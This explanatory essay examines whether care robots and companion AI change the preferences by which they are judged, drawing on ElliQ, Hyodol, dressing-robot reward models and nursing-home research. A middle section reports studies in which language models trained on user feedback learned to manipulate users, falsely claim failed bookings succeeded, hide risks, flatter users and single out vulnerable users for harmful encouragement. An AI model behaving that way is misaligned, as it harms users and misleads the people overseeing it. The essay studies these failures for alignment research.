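# Whether assistive AI systems can shape the preferences they then satisfy

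## Assistive AI in care, and what it means to change a preference

Assistive AI systems are software or robots that adapt to a person and help with daily tasks, communication, company or decisions about care. They include companion robots, conversational agents, robots that help with dressing or feeding, communication aids, and software for monitoring people and planning their care. People use them in care homes, on hospital wards, and in private homes where someone receives regular support because of age, illness or disability. Makers and care agencies intend these systems to serve what users want, and often judge a system by whether its users want to keep it. But living with a system for months can change what a person can do, what she is used to and what she asks for, so the system may have partly shaped the preferences that are taken as evidence in its favour.

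In April 2023, firefighters set up a robot in the living room of Jan Worrell, who was 83 and lived alone near the end of a peninsula on the Washington coast. She had agreed to try it after someone phoned with the offer. The robot, ElliQ, from the Israeli start-up Intuition Robotics, has a lamp-like head that swivels and lights up beside a tablet and a camera, and it starts conversations without waiting for a command. When a firefighter called it "her", Worrell corrected the word to "it". *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026), published in the New York Times, reports that in the first days she turned down a game and then a joke.

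By the end of June she was calling ElliQ her roommate and had cancelled her deposit on an assisted-living place near her daughter. Banse (2023), in *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?*, attributed the cancellation to the robot and a medical alert wristwatch together. In November she told *Coast Chronicles* (2023), a column in the local Chinook Observer, that ElliQ was the best roommate she had had since her husband died. The pilot programme had promised her one free year, but almost three years on she still had the robot. When a storm cut the power, she worried more about ElliQ than about flooding, and she told her yoga friends that seeing it dark and slumped "broke my heart".

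Worrell may well have been wrong about the robot at first and later realized it. But her answers could also have changed for other reasons, some of which would make her later enthusiasm a poorer guide to whether the robot was good for her.

### The systems in use and what they learn

In *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People*, Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues (2025) sort care technology by the problem it is said to solve. Besides companions, they list wearables that track vital signs, home monitoring and fall detection, remote appointments, reminders, and machines that lift or steady people.

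These kinds of devices differ a good deal in what they learn about their users. Before ElliQ speaks, its software uses past conversations and habits to estimate how likely the user is to respond, on a scale from 0 to 100. It can talk if the score is high, but may only move or pulse its light if the score is slightly lower. It then ranks a few dozen health goals, such as sleep, water, medication and contact with other people, picks one, and brings it up by referring to something the user said earlier. Other companion devices log mood, medication, hydration and meal times, according to WTOP's *AI Care Companions for Seniors*, which relies heavily on people who sell or develop such products.

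A monitoring system can learn things its user does not know about. Fetterolf and colleagues imagine a man with dementia who plays music through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, while his son in another state checks how often he talks to it and takes frequent talk as a good sign. Reminder robots may need only a yes or no from the user. In New Hampshire, a university laboratory is piloting a wheeled robot called Stretch with Brian Marquis, who has dementia. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes it rolling into the living room several times a day to ask whether he wants to exercise. Robots for dressing or feeding adapt to how a person's body moves, and communication aids adapt to the words a person tends to choose. Some machines hardly adapt at all, such as the 20 telepresence robots that Hung, Case and colleagues studied in five Canadian care homes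 in *Living with a robot at home* (2026). A relative steers the robot remotely, and the resident doesn't have to do anything.

Assistive AI systems are already in use, though in modest numbers. Intuition Robotics has shipped a few thousand ElliQs in the United States since 2023, mostly through nonprofits and public agencies such as New York's Office for the Aging, according to Fortune (2026). In South Korea, about 14,500 Hyodol dolls, talking companions with the character of a grandchild, are in use, by the maker's count in The Straits Times' *AI dolls bring comfort to lonely seniors in ageing South Korea*. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that French hospitals and care homes are testing conversational robots for people with the disease. But the researcher James Wright, quoted by Banse, found that robots in Japanese care facilities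 were often put in a cupboard after a short period of use. The worry about changed preferences applies to the systems people keep using, and a public agency that pays for those needs a reason to continue.

### Three kinds of evidence about what someone wants

A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants when asked. A *revealed preference* is what her choices, or her use of a system, suggest she wants. *Measured benefit* is a change in her score on a scale of health, function, mood or loneliness. It differs from preference because someone can want a device that doesn't improve her scores, or improve with one she would rather not have.

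Worrell's stated and revealed preferences diverged almost immediately. She said no to the game and the joke, but she let ElliQ stay within reach of her recliner and was soon talking to it. Later, what she said matched what she did. Her affection for ElliQ does not measure whether it benefited her. To measure benefit, the agency running the pilot assessed the health of its 20 participants at the start and planned to do so again after a year.

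Dor Skuler, co-founder of the company that makes ElliQ, told investors that people in the New York and Washington pilots interacted with it an average of 41 times a day and that more than 90 percent reported feeling less lonely. The first figure is revealed preference, though ElliQ itself starts some of the exchanges. The second, as Skuler gave it, is the users' own judgment with no comparison group, rather than a measured benefit.

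Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026) collected all three kinds of evidence in a Japanese study, *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*. They placed a small talking robot called RoBoHoN with five women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone and had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. After 18 months, four of the five wanted to keep it, although the psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. One woman wanted to keep it even though her score on a 15-point depression scale had risen from 6 to 11. Another, whose loneliness had fallen from 34 to 26 on a scale from 20 to 80, declined to keep it because its conversation was repetitive. Neither change can be attributed to the robot alone, because clinicians blamed the first woman's kidney disease for her higher score, and the second had been going to day care more often and seeing more of her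 family. Five cases are too few to settle whether the robot helped, but they show that a person may want to keep it when her score has worsened or decline it when her score has improved.

Lee, Yun and Park (2024), in *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, found something similar in a larger group. Of 35 people who lived with a Hyodol doll for four months, 24 kept it and 11 gave it back. The keepers averaged 4.60 on a five-point measure of use and satisfaction and the returners 2.39, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how their depression or loneliness had changed. However, depression fell by 4.4 points among keepers and 1.4 among returners, and 35 people are too few to rule out a real difference. Nine keepers and no returners had reported a diagnosis of depression, so the keepers' scores may also have had more room to improve.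 *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports a mix of positive and null results across robot trials.

Behaviour needs interpreting too. Some of Lee and colleagues' returners gave the doll back because they thought it would suit someone else better, and one of them said her heart warmed when it called her grandma. Someone who knew only that she had returned it would conclude that she did not like it. Usage logs can mislead in a more basic way. Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues (2023), in *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, logged about 814,000 voice events from RoBoHoN robots in five homes. In a sample of 114 recordings they checked, 64 percent contained television sound. When they kept only the events where the camera detected a face turned towards the robot, about 59,000 remained, and that filter was still often wrong.

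### The loop

Put in order, the process has four steps:

1. The system helps. ElliQ offers talk, reminders and games to someone who sometimes goes days without seeing anyone.
2. The person changes. She picks up new habits, gains or loses abilities, or grows fond of the machine.
3. The person's answers change. "Not now" becomes "my roommate".
4. Someone judges the system, or the service that supplies it, by those answers or by the use that goes with them. If the verdict is good, the help continues and the process starts again.

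The fourth step is routine administration. The Chinook Observer reported that officials in Worrell's county would compile usage data at the end of the trial and then decide whether the programme could continue or expand. This also happens with single users. Figueroa and colleagues first tested their robot with an 88-year-old woman who had Alzheimer's disease. They had solved their technical problems after three months, but left the robot with her for the rest of the planned six because she wanted to keep using it.

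Specialists in the field often count routine use and dependence as success. In *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies in real homes. They describe adoption as leading to "functional dependency" and routine use, and hold that a robot can fully realise its potential only once it is part of the user's routine. They have a point, since a medication reminder is of little use if people abandon it after two weeks. But people could also use a device routinely and depend on it without any benefit to their health. Asking them only whether they want to keep it would not distinguish such a device from one that helps.

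Approval can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Some people in the Washington pilot decided they did not want the robot, including a woman who said she liked her peace and quiet. If an agency surveys only those who still have a robot at the end, it will hear mostly from people who liked it.

### Four explanations of a changed answer

Suppose an agency had asked Worrell in the first week whether she wanted ElliQ and she had said no, but a year later she said yes. At least four things could explain the change, alone or together.

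Someone who changes her mind about a care robot may have learned what its help is like. *Robots in Eldercare* notes that much of what researchers know about older people's opinions of these robots comes from showing them photographs or video clips. In New Hampshire, many older adults in focus groups preferred pet-like robots, and a common reaction to the Stretch robot was that it looked like a coat hanger. Momotaz Begum, who leads the project, says her team learned over time that appearance does not matter. Experience can also turn people against a device. One of Lee and colleagues' participants adored her doll until she noticed that it kept repeating itself, and she gave it back. Whether experience makes someone like a device more or less, the later opinion is better informed and deserves more weight.

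Worrell's health or abilities may have changed. She has scoliosis and carries her groceries up 12 stairs. If the stairs get harder, a device that can call a friend after a fall becomes more valuable to her, even if her tastes stay the same. If she then says yes to the robot, her answer is a sound guide to what she needs now but poor evidence that the robot has done her good. If relying on the robot had caused her to lose some ability, that would be a reason to criticize the robot, but her account of her needs would still be accurate.

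She may have got used to it or become attached. Getting used to a robot can make it harder to do without, unlike what psychologists call *habituation*, a weakening response to something repeated, which would make the robot duller with time. One woman in Figueroa and colleagues' trial spent two months in hospital, worried about her robot throughout, and asked the doctor to let her go home earlier. Another began getting up earlier because she felt ashamed to be in bed while it waited to say good morning. (The five women in this trial are probably the same five as in the Nagata series, judging by dates, ages and diagnoses.) These wishes are real, and they are good evidence that taking the robot away would hurt, but weaker evidence that the person is better off than if it had never come. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old Hyodol user, told the news agency AFP that she prefers the doll to people. She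 too may have fitted her wishes to the company on offer, which philosophers call an *adaptive preference*.

Or she may be answering the question differently. Her idea of what counts as "lonely" may have changed, so that the same rating no longer means the same thing, a problem known as *response shift*. Courtesy can also affect her answer, since people may not want to sound ungrateful about a free robot. Hung and colleagues warn of this in their own American survey, in which the team that demonstrated a delivery robot also asked the questions. In such cases each answer may be honest, but we can't treat the difference between the early and late answers as a change in what she wants.

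There is reason to distrust a reported change in preference when the meaning of the person's answer has changed, and some reason when attachment caused the change. Learning and changed needs are not reasons for distrust. A survey form can't distinguish these four causes, because each produces the same response.

### Incentive and side effect

How a system came to change its user is a separate question from what changed. An *influence incentive* is a feature of a system's objective that rewards changing the user's preferences. ElliQ's availability score could be used with or without such an incentive. If the software uses the score only to choose a good moment to speak, a reluctant user hears from it less. If engineers instead trained the software over months to collect as many replies as possible, the objective would equally reward better timing and turning the user into someone who replies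 more often. Skuler's description fits the first use, but he also said that the company had to work out how to start talking "in a way that makes them likely to respond", which is a step towards the second.

People can become strongly attached to a system that isn't rewarded for changing what they want. The dolls in Lee and colleagues' study barely count as adaptive systems, because they played pre-recorded lines at random and could not hold a two-way conversation. Users still told the doll they loved it, one family gave it their surname, and a husband and wife took it to the park in a backpack and sat it between them on the bench. Nothing in the software rewarded changing what these people wanted, so any such change was a side effect.

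But people wrote those lines. Kim Ji-hee, who heads Hyodol, told AFP that the company made the doll's character dependent on its user because many older Koreans feel empty once nobody needs them. One greeting asks the user to take the doll along on the next outing. Intuition Robotics charges private buyers from $40 a month, so it earns more the longer they keep the robot. A company can therefore have a reason to keep whatever makes users attached, even when its software doesn't optimise for attachment. Engineers can remove the incentive to influence users from a system's objective, and researchers can find side effects by following users over time, but neither remedy changes the incentives of a business that depends on renewals.

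## When a system's objective rewards changing the user

Suppose that engineers train a care robot on its user's reactions. Whether the training rewards the robot for changing her depends on which of her reactions count toward the robot's total reward. The engineers could score the robot by the preferences she had on the first day, those she has at each moment, or those she has at the end. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what follows from each choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They object to their field's habit of treating a person's preferences as one fixed thing that a system learns and then satisfies.

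### A model in which preferences can move

The usual mathematical model of a system that acts over time is the Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with a certain probability, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, the *horizon* H.

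Carroll and colleagues add the person. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the system
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action
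- a family of reward functions R(s, a, s′; θ), one for every cognitive state

The system's action can therefore move the person as well as the world, and she may score the same event differently before and after.

A person's cognitive state, θ, includes more than her tastes. Carroll and colleagues define her reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer about how she currently evaluates each possible event. Her beliefs, mood and tiredness all affect that inference. The model therefore represents learning, attachment and a change in how she interprets the rating scale in the same way, as a new θ.

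To train a system, someone has to decide which θ scores each step. With t numbering the steps from 0 to H − 1, three natural choices are:

- **Real-time reward:** Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ). She scores each step as the person she is at that step.
- **Initial reward:** Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀). The person she was at the start scores every step.
- **Final reward:** Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H). The person she is at the end looks back and scores every step.

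Each objective has rough counterparts in practice. A recommender system that learns from clicks comes close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Having people compare a language model's finished answers resembles final reward, because they judge the answers after reading them, when their preferences may already have changed. A system that learns someone's wishes during set-up and then pursues them resembles initial reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these matches rest on idealised assumptions.

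A single reward function that counts θ as one more feature of the world would still need a rule about which version of her scores each moment. The obvious rule, that she scores each moment as she is at that moment, is the same as real-time reward.

### Ten mornings

Imagine a care-home resident who likes dressing herself, and a robot that can do one of two things each morning. It can prompt her, talking her through the sleeves and buttons while she does the work, or it can dress her. She rates the mornings as follows (the numbers are invented):

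| | Robot prompts her | Robot dresses her |
|---|---|---|
| While she likes dressing herself | 6 | 4 |
| Once she is used to being dressed | 2 | 9 |

How she is treated each morning determines what she prefers the next. If she was prompted to dress herself, she likes doing it, and if she was dressed, she is used to being dressed.

Over ten mornings, her real-time ratings total 60 if the robot always prompts her (6 each morning) and 85 if it always dresses her (4 on the first morning and 9 on each of the other nine). No mixture of the two gives a higher total, so a system that maximises real-time reward dresses her every day. By her starting preferences, always prompting would total 60 and always dressing her would total 40.

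Initial reward keeps her original wishes as the standard, so whether it solves the problem depends on when the system learned them. Suppose the robot arrives after a month in which hurried staff dressed her, and learns her wishes then. By those wishes, ten prompted mornings score 20 and ten dressed mornings score 90. The robot would dress her every day, and if she went back to liking to dress herself, it would still dress her until she was used to it again. This is *lock-in*, in which the system keeps a person in the preferences she held when it learned them. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining may not release her, because someone whom the system has kept in one state will express the same wishes again.

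To say that the robot influenced her, one needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use a *no-action baseline*, the course her preferences would have taken without the system. Write π for the robot's policy and π₀ for doing nothing. The policy influences her if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀),

in other words if it changes the likely sequence of her cognitive states. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences her. Let prompting be the baseline here, on the assumption that staff would prompt her if there were no robot. Real-time reward then creates an incentive for influence, since the only optimal policy dresses her from the first morning.

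This definition also covers side effects. Suppose the home rewards the robot only for speed, and dressing her is quicker than prompting her. The best policy still dresses her, and her preferences change as a result, even though her ratings aren't part of the objective. Carroll and colleagues chose a definition this broad because they doubt that side effects are generally harmless.

### Eight ways to keep score

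Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the robot's best policy over ten mornings under each, for a woman who starts out liking to dress herself and for one who starts out used to being dressed. Prompting is the baseline in both cases.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Starts out liking to dress herself | Starts out used to being dressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers on each morning | Dress | Dress |
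| Final | Hers after the last morning | Dress | Dress |
| Initial | Hers on the first morning | Prompt | Dress |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had each morning without the robot | Prompt | Dress once, then prompt |
| Constrained real-time | Hers on each morning, but the robot may not alter how her preferences develop | Prompt | Prompt |
| Myopic | Hers this morning, ignoring all later ones | Prompt | Dress |
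| Privileged | Those of one version of her that the designers pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version of her, none of whom may lose out | Prompt | Prompt |

Final reward gives the robot an even stronger incentive to dress the woman than real-time reward does, because it uses her final preferences to score every morning, including the one on which she still minded. Ten dressed mornings now earn 90 instead of 85. Dressing her would earn more reward even if the robot were planning for only one morning, since by the end of it she is used to being dressed and gives it a 9. A public agency that judges a companion robot by a survey at the end of a trial year is measuring it the same way, though the agency uses the result to buy robots, not to train them.

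Real-time reward is also flawed because it adds up scores from different versions of a person as if they used the same scale. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person gives 5 when the system leaves her alone and 0 when it influences her. Once influenced, she gives 25 when left alone and 20 when influenced again. Both versions of her would rather be left alone. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone yields a total of 50, while influencing her on all but the last step yields 185, because the influenced version gives higher scores for everything. A care robot trained this way could increase its reward by making its user score more generously, without doing anything she liked better.

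A defender of real-time reward might reply that if the resident really minded, she would have given her first dressed morning a much lower mark. That mark would have to be below −21 for prompting to be the better policy over ten mornings, and below −51 over twenty. But if her starting self may choose marks to influence the total, so may her later self, and each could keep setting more extreme marks to outweigh the other's.

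Initial reward preserves the independence of the woman who likes dressing herself, but it also keeps the woman who is used to being dressed dependent on help. It can also reward changing what a person wants. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can leave him alone or make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. By his original wishes, frightening him is the best policy, because he then drinks the two units he wanted. But he is now worried and short of his new target, and he rates his situation −5, when he used to rate it −1. The example is contrived, but getting people to drink more water is one of ElliQ's actual functions.

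The natural shifts objective lets a person's preferences change as they ordinarily would, so it avoids the plainest form of lock-in. But it leads to an odd plan for the woman who is used to being dressed. If staff had been prompting her, she would have gone back to liking prompts by the second morning, so the robot dresses her once and then starts to prompt. Because the robot has just dressed her, she is still used to being dressed on the second morning and rates the prompt at 2. More generally, the objective assigns no value to an improvement in her preferences that only the robot could have brought about.

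Constrained real-time reward rules out any influence on the user's preferences. After a bad night, the resident might badly need help getting dressed and rate that help highly. But if being dressed once is enough to change what she likes the next day, the constraint forbids the system from dressing her.

Myopic reward gives the robot no reason to plan a change in her preferences or to undo one. It prompts her as long as she prefers that, because prompting then earns a reward of 6 rather than 4. If nurses dress her through a week in hospital, the robot will dress her every morning after she comes home, because dressing her now earns 9 rather than 2. Privileged reward avoids these accidents by treating one version of her preferences as correct, but the result then depends on which version is chosen, and the mathematics doesn't determine that.

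ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable: every version of the person must score the system's policy at least as high as having no system. The robot chooses a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, so no other passing policy is better for one version of her and at least as good for the rest. In the dressing case, only constant prompting passes. Each morning the robot dresses her lowers her starting self's total by 2 points, so even one brings it below 60. This protects a woman who likes to dress herself. But if a woman is already used to being dressed and would give ten mornings of it 90, the robot still prompts her on all ten, because a person she might become would object to being dressed.

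ParetoUD does allow help that every version of her welcomes. Suppose the robot can also lay out her clothes in order, and she rates that 7 while she likes dressing herself and 3 once she is used to being dressed. Ten such mornings score higher than plain prompting on both sets of ratings. But ParetoUD would then also allow the robot to dress her on up to three of those mornings, since seven mornings of laying out clothes at 7 and three of dressing her at 4 still total 61. Adding help that both versions of her welcome thus lets the robot also give some help that one version dislikes, and the objective doesn't specify how much of it to give within that limit.

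Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on the baseline, and changing it reverses their results. Suppose that without a robot the staff would dress the resident, because it saves time. Under constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the robot now dresses her every morning. Under natural shifts, it prompts her once and dresses her from then on. Her ratings are the same as before. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is hard in practice to determine what would happen without the system, and in a care home the answer may depend on how many people are on shift.

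### How far ahead the system looks

Dressing the resident scores higher than prompting her once the robot's horizon reaches two mornings, with a total of 13 for two dressed mornings and 12 for two prompted ones. If she disliked her first dressed morning more, the robot would need a longer horizon, but some horizon would still be long enough because dressing her gains 3 points on every later day. Even if she rated that first morning −100, dressing her would score higher over any horizon of 37 mornings or more.

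Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem covers cases with two cognitive states, no chance events and an irreversible change. If some policy, once the person has changed, earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward per step than any policy that leaves her as she was, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy under real-time reward changes her. The system gives up reward once to change her and gains reward at every later step, so over a long enough horizon the gains always make up for the loss. The dressing case falls outside the theorem because prompting restores her old preference, but the direct calculation gives the same result.

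A shorter horizon is sometimes safer. A robot that plans for one morning under real-time reward has no incentive to dress the woman who likes to dress herself. But a system with a short horizon can also miss delayed harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but leads the user to distrust the site. Only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it, and YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. Similarly, if the woman slowly lost her ability to dress because she relied on the robot, and her ratings fell months later as a result, a system that planned over ten mornings would not account for the drop.

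It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Engineers may build software that picks only the best next action but judges each action by a long-run measure, such as whether the user is still active at the end of the month. Carroll and colleagues show that if the engineers keep retraining the software on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy a long-horizon planner would find. A companion robot tuned for renewals could end up with such a policy even if it never planned beyond its next sentence.

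### The same numbers as good news

Two of the paper's examples are mathematically identical. In one, a recommender system can turn Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories, into someone who loves them. In the other, Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge until she feels energetic, then welcomes it. Bob and Diana each start out rating being left alone at 10 and the intervention at −100. Afterwards, they rate being left alone at −100 and the intervention at 100. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, but many would want it to nudge Diana. An objective that depends only on these numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

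The dressing ratings could also reflect a change that is good for the resident. She might have severe arthritis, so that dressing herself takes most of an hour and leaves her too tired for breakfast with the others. On the first morning she rates being dressed at 4 because she is embarrassed or doesn't know what it will be like. A day later she rates it at 9 and dressing herself at 2. Being dressed is now a relief, and a robot that kept prompting her to dress herself because of her first-day ratings would not be helping her.

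Designers could add the arthritis, the embarrassment and the breakfast to the model, but they would need to know in advance which facts determine whether a change in someone is welcome. They had hoped to avoid that judgment by giving the system an objective. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can help only where every version of the person agrees, which may be too little, or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong.

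### Simulated users, 2024

Toy cases show what an ideal optimiser would do, but real training is imperfect and might never find such policies. Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and other language models supplied the thumbs up or down those users might give. The researchers then trained it towards answers that earned approval and away from those that did not.

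Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or turn violent. In ticket bookings, where the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see it fail, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When users asked whether to try something risky, it left out the bad consequences, and many more users went ahead with the harmful act they had been considering. In conversations about politics, it came to agree with the user however extreme the view. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful under the same training.

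In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into a majority who gave sensible feedback and a minority who approved of harmful encouragement. The minority's background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them from context and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions no longer hinted at gullibility. An average satisfaction score would not reveal this problem, since the people the model harms are satisfied too. This is a concern in care, where some users get much of their daily conversation from a device.

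The remedies were mostly disappointing. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, up to three-quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely fell. The model's scores on public safety tests still improved, which made it look safer than it was. They also had a second model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This worked better, but unevenly. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change from the original model, and showed none at all when only 2 percent of users were susceptible.

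These experiments provide more evidence that models exploit users' preferences than that they change them. In most of the settings, the simulated users' tastes stayed fixed and the model learned which users would reward which behavior. Only the advice setting let the model's words alter what users did and how they later rated it, and Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. No real people took part, and conversations ran to one or two exchanges because training over as many as ten proved unstable. The experiments show that a well-behaved model trained with an ordinary method can learn to exploit weak points in the feedback. A user whose tastes can shift over several months would be another weak point, but a two-turn simulation can't test whether a model would exploit it.

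### From simulation to products

Developers have since trained on the reactions of real users, at least for general-purpose assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a method built on the Meta AI chatbot, where users can give an answer a "Love" reaction. The developers trained a classifier to predict, from up to ten turns of conversation, whether an answer would earn one. They used that prediction as one of three rewards, alongside one for helpfulness, based on expert annotators' comparisons, and one for safety. To the extent that this training rewards only the next answer, it resembles myopic reward. The other two rewards may limit how far training favors answers that earn "Love" reactions, but the failed remedies of 2024 are a reason to test that rather than assume it.

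So far, the familiar result of training on approval is flattery, which requires no long-range planning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which people's feedback biases the reward a model learns from, making the model more likely to agree with users. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, calls flattery a predictable result of feedback that rewards affirmation, and notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw overly flattering updates. It also cites reports of users who were frightened by their own delusions while the assistant kept affirming them. Relatives who read the exchanges said the users had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as evidence for the delusions. In those cases, the flattery changed the users as well as pleasing them.

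It is harder to establish whether anyone trains a care system this way. Skuler's account of ElliQ doesn't specify what, if anything, its software learns from users' responses. The Hyodol dolls played recorded lines at random, so users' approval couldn't affect what they said. Neither product is known to have been trained on ratings or engagement, but two products are too few to rule out such training elsewhere. A companion robot built on a general-purpose language model would also inherit whatever tendencies that model's training had rewarded, even if the robot's maker collected no ratings.

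### Limits, faster learning and other targets

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that any system people use for long will shape what they want, and try to limit how. A system may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- It should not set her momentary wants against her longer-term commitments and values.
- At the end of the period, she should not regret how it went.
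- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third constraint limits Δ(t), the distance at each step between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under the baseline policy. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and each Δ(t) must stay under a cap. Suppose the two versions of the resident are a distance of 1 apart, the cap allows a change that large, and the budget for ten mornings is 3. The robot may then dress her three times. A fixed budget limits the amount of influence but doesn't prevent bad timing, so a robot maximising her real-time ratings would choose the last three mornings, for a total of 64, and leave her used to being dressed just as the count stopped.

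The regret constraint relies on the resident's preferences at the end of the period, so it has the same weakness as final reward. After ten mornings of being dressed, she would regret nothing. The limit on influence therefore has to provide most of the protection, and it depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest fitting the baseline to the setting. A teaching system might be compared with a human tutor and, by analogy, a care robot with a good care worker. They concede that a no-intervention baseline serves people badly when their present course is itself harmful, as in addiction. They also criticise ParetoUD as likely to recommend doing nothing in most real situations. Their scheme avoids this by allowing some change, but it leaves others to choose the distance measure, the budget and the baseline. It is a formal sketch, and they report no experiments.

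*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examines lock-in more closely by simulating a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, the assistant's model of its user moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values, and her values move a fraction α of the way towards the model. Her values also move a fraction w of the way towards those that suit her circumstances. If the values that suit her circumstances shift at a steady speed v, and we ignore neighbours and chance, these rules imply that her own values lag behind by v(1 + α/λ)/w. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, the lag is three times what it would be without an assistant. If the assistant learns faster, with λ at 0.5, the lag is 1.4 times what it would be without one.

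The model also contains what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, in which people use an assistant more the better it matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their lives. Someone recovering from a broken hip might keep using and liking an assistant that learned her wishes when she could barely stand. High use would then be a poor sign that it was serving her well. These results come from equations and simulations, not observed users. Faster learning also addresses only lock-in. A robot that relearned the resident's wishes every morning would still end up dressing her permanently after her week in hospital.

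Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences shift too much with time and context to serve as the standard for a broad assistant. They would instead have the system meet the norms of its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A care home might agree that a robot should help residents do what they can and want to do themselves before doing it for them. That norm would settle what the robot should do on most mornings without anyone adding up ratings. The home would still need an exception for the woman with arthritis, and someone who knows her well enough to notice when it applies.

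## How help changes ability, and ability changes what people ask for

An assistive system can leave people wanting more help even if nothing in its objective rewards changing them. Suppose a robot starts buttering a man's bread because his hands shake. He gets less practice, so he becomes slower and messier at it, or assumes he has. Months later his daughter asks whether he would like to do it himself again, and he says he would rather leave it to the robot. He means it, and he may well be right given how his hands are now, but his answer doesn't show that he needed the robot in the first place.

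When people get help with a task, they practice it less, which reduces their ability or confidence, and they then sincerely ask for more help. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and more often with human helpers than with machines.

### Puzzles and morning care

Jerry Avorn, a physician, and Ellen Langer, a psychologist, tested whether help alone could make people less able. In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982), they scored 72 nursing-home residents on a simple jigsaw puzzle. They then helped one group with puzzles, gave a second group only encouragement, and had no contact with a third. On a second test, the helped group did worse than before, while the encouraged group did better. Both groups had spent time with a friendly researcher, so company and attention can't explain the difference.

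People who watched someone else place the pieces probably concluded that they weren't up to it, or stopped trying as hard. Doing puzzles with a helper can't have weakened anyone's hands, but confidence can fall much faster than strength. Nobody needs to finish a jigsaw, though, so we can't tell from a lower score whether these residents would have asked for more help with washing or eating.

*Excess Disability During Morning Care in Nursing Home Residents with Dementia* (Rogers, Holm and colleagues, 2000) compared the usual morning care of 84 residents with care that drew on the skills each resident still had, using prompts and extra time before hands-on help. Excess disability is inability beyond what a person's illness explains. With the second kind of care, the same residents did more for themselves within days. Dementia does not recede that quickly, so part of what had looked like the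 disease came from the usual care, which gave residents no chance to use some of the abilities they still had.

### What staff respond to

The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues spent much of the 1980s studying morning care in nursing homes. For *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (1980), Barton, Baltes and Orzech recorded 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days. Residents mostly looked after themselves, but staff most often supported dependence, which in the team's coding included urging a resident to accept help with washing and scolding her for washing alone. According to Lukas, whose German-language account covers five of the team's observation studies, a resident who had just done something unaided was about three times as likely to get a response that supported dependence as one that supported independence.

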